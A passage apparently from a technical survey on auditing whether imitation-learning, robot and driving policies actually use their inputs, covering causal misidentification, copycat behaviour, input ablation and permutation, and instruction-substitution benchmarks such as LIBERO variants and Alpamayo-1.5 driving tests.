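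The policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the brake indicator light is on. When this policy drives on its own, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. De Haan and colleagues call this error *causal misidentification*, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. The policy trained without the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

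The researchers compared policies trained with and without the expert's previous action as an input, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the "confounded" condition, the observation included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. In the "original" condition, the researchers left the game screen unchanged and replaced the previous action with random noise in the control tasks. Architectures and demonstrations were the same in both conditions. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

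Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training, and in the game Pong the confounded policy had the lower validation loss but scored worse in play. In the held-back demonstrations, the previous action is the expert's and still predicts the next one well. In play, the previous action is the policy's own, so a policy that relies on it tends to repeat its mistakes.

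De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results from a 2019 driving study by Wang, Devin and colleagues, who trained policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
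| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

History improved prediction and made the driving worse, though the spread in collisions is wide.

Readings of a robot's own position can have a similar effect. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with readings of the arm's position and one without them to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. Both succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height. The policy with the readings failed every time on tables of 72 and 90 cm, while the policy without them succeeded in all 30 attempts at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. When the researchers corrected the readings for the change in height, the policy that used them again succeeded every time. It had learned to rely on a table height that never varied in training.

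### Searching for the inputs that matter

When researchers suspect one input, they can train one policy with it and another without it, then compare the two. This becomes impractical with many inputs because the number of combinations grows too fast. If each of an observation's n variables may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is more than a billion for 30 variables.

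De Haan and colleagues train one network instead of a separate policy for each of the 2ⁿ sets of variables. During training, they randomly hide different variables and give the network an input that marks which ones are hidden, so it can act as any of these policies. Choosing among the policies requires evidence from outside the demonstrations. They can run the network with different variables hidden and record the total reward, or they can find situations where the policies' actions differ most and ask the expert what to do. In both cases, they fit a simple model that weights each variable by how much including it helps, so they don't have to try every combination.

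On the two control tasks, the reward-based search found the correct variables and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. It also worked in the Atari games, although asking the expert questions did not help there. The method requires variables that each carry one kind of information. Results got worse when the researchers mixed the variables of one control task together, because hiding any one of them then removed both useful and misleading information. Camera images must first go through a separate network that tries to split them into suitable variables.

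### The copycat problem

The most common form of causal misidentification involves an agent's own past actions. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named it the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a recording might show a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action would predict every moment correctly except the one when the car sets off, but if it controlled the car, the car would never leave the light.

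To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. For all six simulated robots they studied, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator.

Their remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. Because the previous action also helps predict the next one, the second network is given the correct next action too, so the policy loses only the information about the past that has no bearing on what to do now. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this change alone made errors on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger, but raised the average reward from 293 to 683.

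Although the added history gave policies a shortcut, those that saw two observations still did better than those that saw one in five of the six environments. They needed the history because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the robot is moving.

Newer imitation methods don't always copy their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues repeated the predictability test on older policies, which output a single best action, and on *diffusion policies*, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The older policies depended on past actions more than the expert did, but the diffusion policies depended on them far less. The diffusion policies performed better when trained to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, so the input they had neglected was the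 history.

*BPP* (2026) still says that added history often hurts robot imitation, but Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the harm less widespread when they trained close to 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. Longer histories did not affect success on a simple lifting task. They reduced success on two harder tasks when data were scarce, but the loss shrank with more demonstrations. One widely used architecture failed badly with long histories, while another did well. Comparing agents trained with and without history can therefore give different results for the same task, depending on the amount of data and the network.

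Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute these failures to *covariate shift*, in which a policy's small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. They would collect expert advice in those situations, and results from Wen and colleagues give this view some support. On a simulated walking robot, a method using 1,000 expert queries achieved a reward of 2,170, while Wen and colleagues' own method, which used none, achieved 1,296.

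Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a related case that more data would not fix. They keep a trained robot policy unchanged and add a small module that learns to correct it from moments when a human operator takes over. If the policy proposes action b and the operator performs action h, the module's target is the correction h − b. It seems natural to show the module b, the action it has to correct. But for any correction Δ that the module outputs,

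Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The left side is the module's error in predicting the correction, and the right side is the error of the complete action, b + Δ, in imitating the operator. A module that sees b can cancel it exactly, so learning the correction becomes the same problem as learning the operator's whole action from scratch. A small module with few examples can't do that well, and cancelling b discards the skill of the policy the module was supposed to improve.

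The proof covers the best possible module, and a trained one might behave differently, so the practical evidence comes from comparing two trained modules. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the original policy succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a module that saw only the size of the proposed movement raised this to 95 per cent, while adding one that saw the full proposed action lowered it to 40 per cent. Each figure is an average over only ten trials. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered above the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

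## Removing or scrambling an input of a trained agent

A blind baseline takes a second training run, which is expensive and requires the training data. A tester who has only the finished agent can disable one input without changing the weights and see how the agent's behaviour changes. The result depends heavily on what the agent receives in place of the real input.

### Ways to disable an input

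| Method | What the policy receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking | An empty instruction, a black image or zeros | The blank may never have occurred in training |
| Noise | The real input with random disturbance added | Weak noise leaves the information readable, and strong noise is unfamiliar |
| Shuffling | The same input from another test episode | It may clash with the rest of the situation |
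| Resampling | A value drawn from a wider set of situations, such as the training data | It may clash with the rest of the situation |
| Gibberish | A meaningless string or an unrelated sentence | The text is unfamiliar, and its effect may depend on the words chosen |

If disabling an input makes no difference, the policy probably didn't need it in those situations. A drop in performance is harder to interpret because, as with π0 on the Object suite, the missing input may simply have disrupted the policy.

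In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction on the four LIBERO suites. Success on the Object suite hardly changed. They report a significant drop only on the Long suite, and suggest that long tasks need more guidance from language. But Lian and colleagues' policy did well on that suite without seeing the instruction, so the scene alone is enough for most of its tasks. The empty instruction may instead have disrupted OpenVLA-OFT because the policy had never received one before. It is also surprising that they don't report a significant drop on the Goal suite, where the instruction is essential.

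Jiang and colleagues scrambled instructions by replacing either the nouns with random ones or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. In both cases, they measured success at the original task. The table shows these results on the Object suite alongside those from the earlier test, in which a valid instruction named another object in view.

| Policy | Original instruction | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence | Goes to the other object when validly asked |
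|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 1.8% |

GR00T N1.7 lost 46 points when an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction. This drop alone doesn't show that the model followed its instructions, because it almost never went to a different object when the instruction named one. The words influenced its actions without determining which object it chose. Substituting random nouns and leaving the rest of the sentence intact caused a much smaller drop.

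### The permutation procedure

Shuffling avoids blanks, because every value the policy receives is a real one. The systematic version, *permutation*, works like this:

1. Run the frozen policy on a set of episodes. Record its average score, S₀, and the values of the input under test.
2. Pair each episode at random with another one.
3. Run every episode again from the same starting point. Feed the policy the paired episode's values for the input under test and the real values for everything else.
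4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new pairings, and call the average score S₁.
5. Report the drop, S₀ − S₁, together with how much it varied between pairings.

An instruction stays the same throughout an episode, so swapping it is simple. Sensor readings change from moment to moment, and mixing moments from different episodes would make the signal jump about, so the tester has to swap the whole sequence. Even then, recorded readings don't respond to the agent's actions, so a recorded speed, for example, won't reflect the agent's braking.

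The size of the drop also depends on the mix of tasks. In the earlier 95/5 scene, suppose a policy that follows its instructions succeeds every time when given the real ones. After shuffling, it succeeds only when the shuffled instruction matches the real one, which is 90.5 per cent of the time. A policy that ignores its instructions and always performs the common task stays at 95 per cent. The policy that follows instructions therefore drops by only 9.5 points, and after shuffling it scores lower than the one that ignores them.

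If a scene has only one task, shuffling instructions within that scene changes nothing. The tester can borrow instructions from other scenes, but these may name objects that aren't there, so a drop in performance could come from the impossible request.

In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) used a version of this test to choose sensor readings for simulated walking robots. They replaced one reading at a time with random values from the range it had taken during training, and discarded readings whose replacement did little harm. They ran the test on an extra policy trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the input layer, so that the policy wouldn't depend too much on any single reading.

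The amount of dropout could change whether an input looked harmful or essential. For example, the horizontal position of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, has no bearing on how to hop, and including it had slowed learning. With 10 per cent dropout, randomizing the position raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451. With 1 per cent dropout, randomizing it lowered the score from 2,685 to 983. Both results can be correct because they describe different policies, and the second policy had come to depend on the position. Dropout may help a designer decide which sensors to include, but someone auditing an existing agent needs to test that agent.

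### Meaningless instructions and missing objects

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a task in which a simulated arm picks up a bottle of salad dressing and puts it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movement and still picked up the dressing. They then restored the instruction and changed the scene. When they swapped the dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the arm took the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for where the dressing usually stood and grasped at the air.

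Carrying out a scene's only familiar task is a reasonable guess when the instruction is meaningless, since demonstrations never show what to do in that case. Zhou and colleagues argue instead that the policy should have recognized that the string had no meaning. The grasp at the missing bottle is stronger evidence of neglect, since the bottle was clearly absent from the image. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, though, the habit could be tied either to the scene or to the object's name.

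These examples are illustrations without success counts, but the measured results for moved objects are consistent with them. The success rates of the policies OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. The stronger π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

The near-identical movement under gibberish seems to conflict with the large drops that Jiang and colleagues found under unrelated sentences. The choice of replacement may explain the difference, since an unrelated sentence contains real words that a network may associate with other movements, while a string such as "xxx" has few such associations. A tester who tried only one kind of replacement could misjudge how sensitive a policy is to language.

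### A driving model that brakes too little

Driving researchers often score a model *open-loop*, comparing its planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, without letting the plan control a car. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CADET* that an earlier team removed the perception input and found these scores almost unchanged, an early sign that the models might not need cameras. A car's own speed and recent motion are usually enough to predict its path over the next few seconds. The result showed that the scores were a poor test of perception, but it did not show whether the models had detected the hazards around them.

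Cercola and colleagues separated these questions for Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model for driving. It receives images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers usually sampled six paths for each situation.

They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, between 8 and 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths entered the area of road it occupied. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0 per cent. The model didn't ignore the obstacle completely. When the obstacle was 8 metres ahead, most plans had the car brake almost to a stop, but too late to avoid it.

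To find out which inputs determined the plans, the researchers took 120 recorded clips of moderate-speed driving on curving roads and changed one input at a time. They blanked the cameras, removed the whole motion history, removed only the record of the car's turning, or swapped in the reasoning from another clip. They then measured how far each change shifted the planned path along the road and sideways.

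| Input disabled | Effect on distance travelled | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Motion history | By far the largest | Much closer to that of the cameras |
| Cameras | Roughly a tenth as large | Much more important relative to motion history |
| Written reasoning | Smallest | Not singled out |

The cameras therefore had much more relative influence on the car's path than on its speed. A single score for "use of vision" would have hidden this difference. In a second set of 120 clips, which included roadworks, crowds of pedestrians and unusual behaviour by other vehicles, removing the motion history still changed the distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras.

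These ratios alone don't establish neglect. A planner that doesn't know its current speed can't work out how far it will travel, so even an excellent planner should change its plan a great deal when that information is removed. On an open road, the camera images may also give it little reason to change speed.

The same caution applies to a comparison across 273 recorded situations with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a good driver would also have paid little attention to how far away they were. The matched scenes provide stronger evidence because the obstacle in them did require a different plan.

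The written reasoning also had little effect on speed. In one simulated test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance increased by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, but it shows that the text can change greatly with little change in the plan.

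### Letting the model drive

A bad plan might do no harm if the model corrects it a moment later. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran *closed-loop* tests, in which the model's actions moved the simulated car and the model replanned from the new view.

In the first test, they took 24 scenes reconstructed from real driving and placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, far enough for the car to stop with gentle braking. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had driven without a collision before the vehicle was added.

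An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so a second test used a car already in the recording. In one version the car kept driving, and in the other it stopped at a point on its recorded route. In 24 scenes, only braking could prevent a collision with the stopped car. Alpamayo-1.5 drove only about 2 metres per second slower in these scenes than when the car kept driving, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. It never hit the car when the car kept moving.

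### Could the model have stopped?

These collisions have at least three possible explanations. The model might not encode the obstacle, it might be unable to generate a braking path, or it might encode the obstacle and be able to generate a braking path but fail to connect the two.

A probe on the model's visual features distinguished scenes with an obstacle from the matching empty ones with an *AUC* of 0.998. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random obstacle scene above a random empty one, and chance is 0.5. The first explanation therefore fails for these simulated scenes.

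To test the second, the researchers used *guidance*. The path generator refines noise into a path in steps, and at each step they used the obstacle's exact position and size to push the path towards stopping short of it. They left the network's weights, images, motion history and reasoning unchanged. The share of paths that entered the obstacle's footprint fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left too little room to stop, so about a quarter of the original failures were probably unavoidable. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none.

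The generator can therefore produce a stopping path when guided towards one. But guidance acts directly on the path, so the experiment doesn't show that clearer visual information alone would have been enough.

In a further experiment, the researchers estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own visual features and used those estimates for the guidance. At the new sites, this reduced the share of bad paths from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent, while supplying the exact position reduced it to 6.0 per cent. The features evidently contained much of what the model needed to stop in time. But the estimators failed in the other simulator, which rendered scenes differently. Even after retraining on its images, they distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped cars from moving ones. The probe's near-perfect score shows that the model encoded the presence of an obstacle,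 but not that it encoded a need to brake.

Two other driving models showed related problems. Senna, which outputs a decision in words, chose to slow down or stop 12 per cent of the time whether or not there was a stopped vehicle ahead, although it often mentioned the vehicle. VaVAM plans from video. When the researchers replaced its video with a single repeated frame, none of its paths entered the obstacle's footprint, because the paths had become too short to reach it. Disabling the input therefore made the model look safer on this measure without making it better at avoiding obstacles.

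### Reasoning that contradicts the scene

Removing a model's written reasoning shows whether its plan depends on that reasoning. Replacing it with reasoning that calls for a different action is a more demanding test. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried both on a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They wrote five replacement rationales: a warning about an approaching pedestrian, and calls for emergency braking at a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn.

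Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same path with all five, even when the researchers also masked the images, the motion history or both. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also kept to nearly the same path as long as it had the images. Its paths began to differ when the images were masked, and differed clearly when the motion history was masked too. Two general-purpose vision-language models produced degenerate paths once the images were masked, so they gave no useful comparison.

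These results agree with Cercola and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo's reasoning has little influence, but the two studies differ on how much its vision matters. With the reasoning removed, Chembu and colleagues found that masking the images while keeping the motion history caused large errors both along the road and sideways. Masking the motion history while keeping the images caused smaller errors. Cercola and colleagues found the reverse for distance travelled.

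Several differences in method could explain this. Chembu and colleagues masked the internal tokens that carry the images and compared each path with the human driver's. Cercola and colleagues blanked the cameras and compared each path with the model's own path when it had every input. Chembu and colleagues also judged the size of the errors by eye, on one scene. The 120 clips are therefore better evidence about the model's general behaviour, and the single scene mainly shows that vision can matter a great deal in a particular case.

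One scene is also limited evidence that text never affects the plan. Chembu and colleagues suggest that their finding explains why driving models respond badly to hypothetical changes described in a prompt. Yet across their benchmark's 1,000 such prompts, Alpamayo's path stayed essentially the same in only 34 per cent and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8 per cent. Text in the prompt often influenced the path but seldom had the right effect.

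In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on a larger scale. They trained a vision-language model to reason about a scene and then plan, and scored its driving over a three-second horizon on scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark.

| Change made to the trained model's inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Cropped images with added noise | 91.86 | 90.79 |
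| Images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Driving decision from another scenario in the reasoning | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The images and reasoning could be badly wrong with almost no effect on the score. The unfamiliarity of the altered inputs isn't a serious concern here, since it would probably lower the scores.

Song and colleagues also made small changes to the car's reported motion, which disrupts the model less than removing it altogether. They added a sideways velocity equal to 10 per cent of the car's speed. In a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. A planner should respond to its velocity, but this response was much too large. When they mirrored the car's past path from left to right, the model planned a turn in the wrong direction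 in every sample they inspected, while its reasoning still described the correct one.

### Inputs that back each other up

Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same distance, and its policy can work with either. Disabling either sensor alone makes no difference. A tester who disables only one at a time would conclude that the policy doesn't use distance, but disabling both would make it fail.

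A robot's cameras can partly substitute for each other. Fei and colleagues tested policies with one camera looking at the scene from outside and another on the robot's wrist. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out both cameras, but three policies still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time when they blacked out only the outside one. Changes in lighting did these policies little harm, partly because the wrist camera's close-up view changed less.

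OpenREAD's written reasoning also behaved like a backup. It had no visible effect while the images were available, so a tester who altered only the reasoning would have concluded that it was unused. To find these backups, testers have to disable combinations of inputs. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so in practice testers have to focus on inputs that could plausibly carry the same information.

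Whether one input can substitute for another can also depend on how the tester measures performance. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy that received no readings of its arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, it predicted the next movement about as accurately as the full policy, because the images largely showed where the arm was. When it controlled the arm, the images were not a good enough substitute for completing a grasp, and its success rate on the Object suite was 18.2 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for the full policy.

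Some inputs influence an agent's action only in combination with others. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions sent a robot in clearly different directions when paired with the usual images, but not when researchers replaced those images with mismatched ones. A single measure of how much the robot uses language would therefore apply only to the images used in the test.

### Inputs that matter only in rare situations

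An average success rate can hide the importance of an input that is vital in only one episode in a hundred. If a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes, and disabling a warning signal lowers that to 94 per cent, the drop could easily be mistaken for chance variation in a test of 500 episodes, where the success rate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the spread of results as well as the average. Their agent defended a simulated computer network and was penalised for every machine an attacker controlled. One version of the agent averaged a reward of about −14 with all its inputs. Hiding which machines the attacker had scanned usually made little difference to this version, but in some episodes its reward fell as low as −812. It had also occasionally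 done very badly during training, so the missing input may not have caused every extreme loss. Running the same episodes with and without the input would help to show which losses came from hiding it.

Driving data have the same problem. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, for moments when a car was still heading at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path, and found only a handful. A tester who blanked the cameras across the whole dataset would learn almost nothing about emergency braking, so the researchers had to construct their obstacle scenes.

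The opposite error, relying on something irrelevant, can be just as rare. Guo and colleagues removed individual road users from the internal scene description of SparseDrive, a driving planner. On average, those that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on its path as those that couldn't. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Removing the irrelevant ones changed the standard open-loop error by less than 0.1 metres.

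## Substituting a different valid input

Blank and scrambled instructions may be unfamiliar to a policy, and they often have no clear right response. Replacing the instruction with a different valid one avoids both problems, because the policy receives an ordinary sentence and scene, and the tester knows what the new sentence calls for. Substitution is therefore a stricter test than removal, which can show that the instruction affects the policy's behavior but not that the policy follows it.

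The new instruction has to name a task that is possible from the same starting position but has a different result. For example, swapping the ten original instructions in LIBERO's Spatial suite wouldn't work, because all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start.

### Three outcomes to report

After a swap, the agent may do the new task, the old task or neither, and the tester should report how often each happens. As in the example of the cup and the bowl, the success rate alone can't distinguish an agent that repeats the old task from one that completes neither.

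These shares need baselines. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, point out that if a scene has k tasks, a policy that ignores language can complete the requested task at most 1/k of the time. Testers should also compare the share of "neither" outcomes with the policy's failure rate under its original instructions, since some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the substitution.

### The same policy in two kinds of scene

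Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. In the episodes with swapped instructions, they started the robot from the initial state of one LIBERO task and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They checked the goals of every task in the suite and recorded the first task the robot completed.

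In the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97 per cent of swapped episodes. In the Object suite, where the objects around each target reveal the task, it completed the new task in at most 1 per cent of swapped episodes and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent.

Xie and Alanwar also degraded the wording of the new instruction. They tested a second policy, π0.5, over another 5,400 episodes. The table shows how often each policy completed the new task.

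| New instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | π0.5, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% | 0–1% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% | 0–1% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% | 0–1% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% | 0–1% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% | 0–1% |

In the Goal suite, when the instruction was unreadable, the policies defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove. They completed the requested task only when it was the default, which is why the success rate is close to one in ten.

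The contrast might have arisen because OpenVLA-OFT was trained separately for each suite, so Xie and Alanwar tested a single version trained on all four LIBERO suites. It completed the new task 98 per cent of the time in the Goal suite and never in the Object suite. The same network can follow instructions in one scene and disregard them in another, so success in one scene is weak evidence about others.

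### Why two policies treat a redundant instruction differently

In the Object suite, π0.5 completed the new task in 28 per cent of swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30 per cent, and neither in 42 per cent. Both policies had trained on LIBERO demonstrations in which these instructions were redundant, so redundancy alone can't explain why π0.5 responded to the swap and OpenVLA-OFT didn't.

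Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe. That is plausible, but the policies also differ in architecture and in how they generate movements, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. Pretraining probably contributed, because Zhang and colleagues found signs that π0.5 could already connect an object's name with its location in an image before its LIBERO training, but little sign that the related policy π0 could.

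The 42 per cent may include many episodes in which the instruction had a strong but wrong effect. In Zhang and colleagues' swap tests, π0.5 first closed its gripper at the newly named object's training location in 157 of 200 episodes. It went to the scene's usual target in 36 and to the named object itself in 2. OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual target in all 100 of its episodes.

An arm that goes to the named object's old place will usually pick up something else, which counts as "neither". It can also appear to follow the scene, because the Object suite has only two target positions and the scene's usual target is sometimes now in the named object's old place. Recording where the arm goes as well as which object it picks up helps to detect both cases.

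The two studies report different results for how often π0.5 follows the instruction, but their figures of 28 per cent and 2 in 200 aren't directly comparable, because a first grasp in the wrong place doesn't rule out later success and the object pairs were different. In both studies, the instruction influenced π0.5 much more than it influenced OpenVLA-OFT. As in the tests that removed instructions, redundancy made it possible, but not inevitable, for a model to neglect the instruction.

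### A visual cue that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a model neglect its instructions. They fine-tuned it on the Goal suite twice. In one run, they painted a small square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. In the other, they left the images unchanged. If a policy stops using an instruction whenever the image identifies the task, the run with squares should have produced a policy that ignored language.

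The policy did not rely on the squares. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 93 per cent for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that the square indicated in only 7 to 8 per cent of episodes. The policy trained without squares, which had not learned what they meant, completed the same tasks in 3 to 6 per cent.

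In this experiment, the instruction and the square each made the other redundant, and the policy learned to use only the instruction. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already use language well enough to fit the demonstrations, which left little error for the square to reduce. By this account, the policy in the Object suite learned to use the layout first.

The result is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because Xie and Alanwar didn't train a policy with the square as its only cue. A policy fine-tuned this way might not have learned to use the square under any circumstances. They acknowledge that their evidence linking redundancy to neglect is a correlation across three suites, and that their one attempt to change the training data didn't produce the predicted effect.

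### Keeping the instruction and swapping the images

*LA4VLA* kept the instruction fixed and changed the images. It trained a VLA on short movements in a single direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, and tested 100 cases under each of four conditions. It measured how often the predicted movement ended on the side the instruction called for (chance is 50 per cent) and how closely its direction matched the demonstrated one, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

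| Images | Ended on the instructed side | Match with demonstrated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Usual images | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Unrelated images of the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| Images from the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

The 35 per cent is about three standard errors below chance, so images from the opposite movement drew the arm towards the wrong side. But a policy that followed the images would almost never have ended on the instructed side, and its match would have been close to −1, so much of the effect looks like disruption.

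Swapping images also gives results that are harder to interpret than swapping instructions. The researchers left the arm's reported position unchanged, so a new image could show the arm somewhere other than that position. And if the instruction is to move down towards a target that the new image shows above the arm, it's unclear what the policy should do.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built their tests into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. Its 50 tasks fall into four suites, whose instructions involve, respectively, objects that used to be background, different objects to pick up, long sequences with new targets, and objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. The benchmark separately scores the new task and the task the agent was trained to do in that scene.

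| Policy | Touched the newly named object | Touched the trained task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

An arm can touch both objects in one attempt, so the same attempt can count toward both contact figures. π0.5 touched the right object more than twice as often as it completed the new task, so the success rate alone would understate how often it chose the right object.

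Hou and Zhao's benchmark, LangGap, contains 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones that start from the same scenes. They confirmed in the simulator that the robot could grasp each new target, reach each new destination and register a success. They then ran π0.5 20 times on every task.

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 93.8% |
| Which kind of object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
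| Where to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects to move | 5 | 11.0% |
| Opening a drawer instead | 3 | 31.7% |

The policy succeeded in none of its 260 attempts. Hou and Zhao conclude that it almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination. They may be right, but they report only success, which doesn't distinguish an arm that put the bowl in its usual place from one that tried to put it on the stove and missed. They also tested π0, which succeeded on 8.6 per cent of the new tasks. It succeeded on only 48.3 per cent of the original tasks in their setup, so inability probably explains part of its low score on the new ones.

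Results depend heavily on which new instructions are chosen. When the new instruction named a different object to pick up, π0.5 succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time in LIBERO-CF's Object suite, 28 per cent in Xie and Alanwar's test and 37.7 per cent in LangGap's tasks from the Object suite. Within LangGap, success rates for individual object changes ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, so a tester who tried only a few substitutions could badly misjudge this policy.

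### Grasping skill without the right target

Another way to separate instruction following from skill is to put familiar objects in familiar places where they did not appear during training. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick up a named object from a table holding an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. Each object appeared in three of five places during training, and the test put it in the other two, where the model had seen only other objects.

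| Pairings | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With new pairings, the arm still grasped something in 31 of 100 episodes, but it never succeeded with the right object. It ended near the named object only 2 per cent of the time (last column), whereas an arm that ignored the instruction and went to one of the five places at random would have done so about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that the arm was responding to the object's name by going to places where that object had stood in training, although an arm that stopped between places would also have a low rate.

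Emukpere and colleagues also trained SmolVLA with objects scattered anywhere on the table. It grasped some object in 12 per cent of episodes and ended with the named one in 2 per cent, about what it would get if it chose which of the five objects to grasp at random. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no meaningful difference.

Success rose to 15 per cent when only one object was on the table. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the failures with several objects came from choosing the target, not from carrying out the grasp. Choosing clearly mattered, but the arm still failed in 85 per cent of episodes with one object, so weak grasping must also account for much of the problem.

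### Messages between agents

When one agent sends messages to another, the receiver is meant to use them as input. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that researchers often measure as one. *Positive signaling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that at least one message makes the receiver behave differently than it would after an empty message.

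Lowe and colleagues warn that an empty message, like a blank instruction, may simply disrupt the network. Cope and Schoots (2021) consider positive listening a relatively weak requirement. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, they define a stricter version, *positive listening with sensitivity* s, which requires the agent's response to the actual message to differ from its response to at least s other messages.

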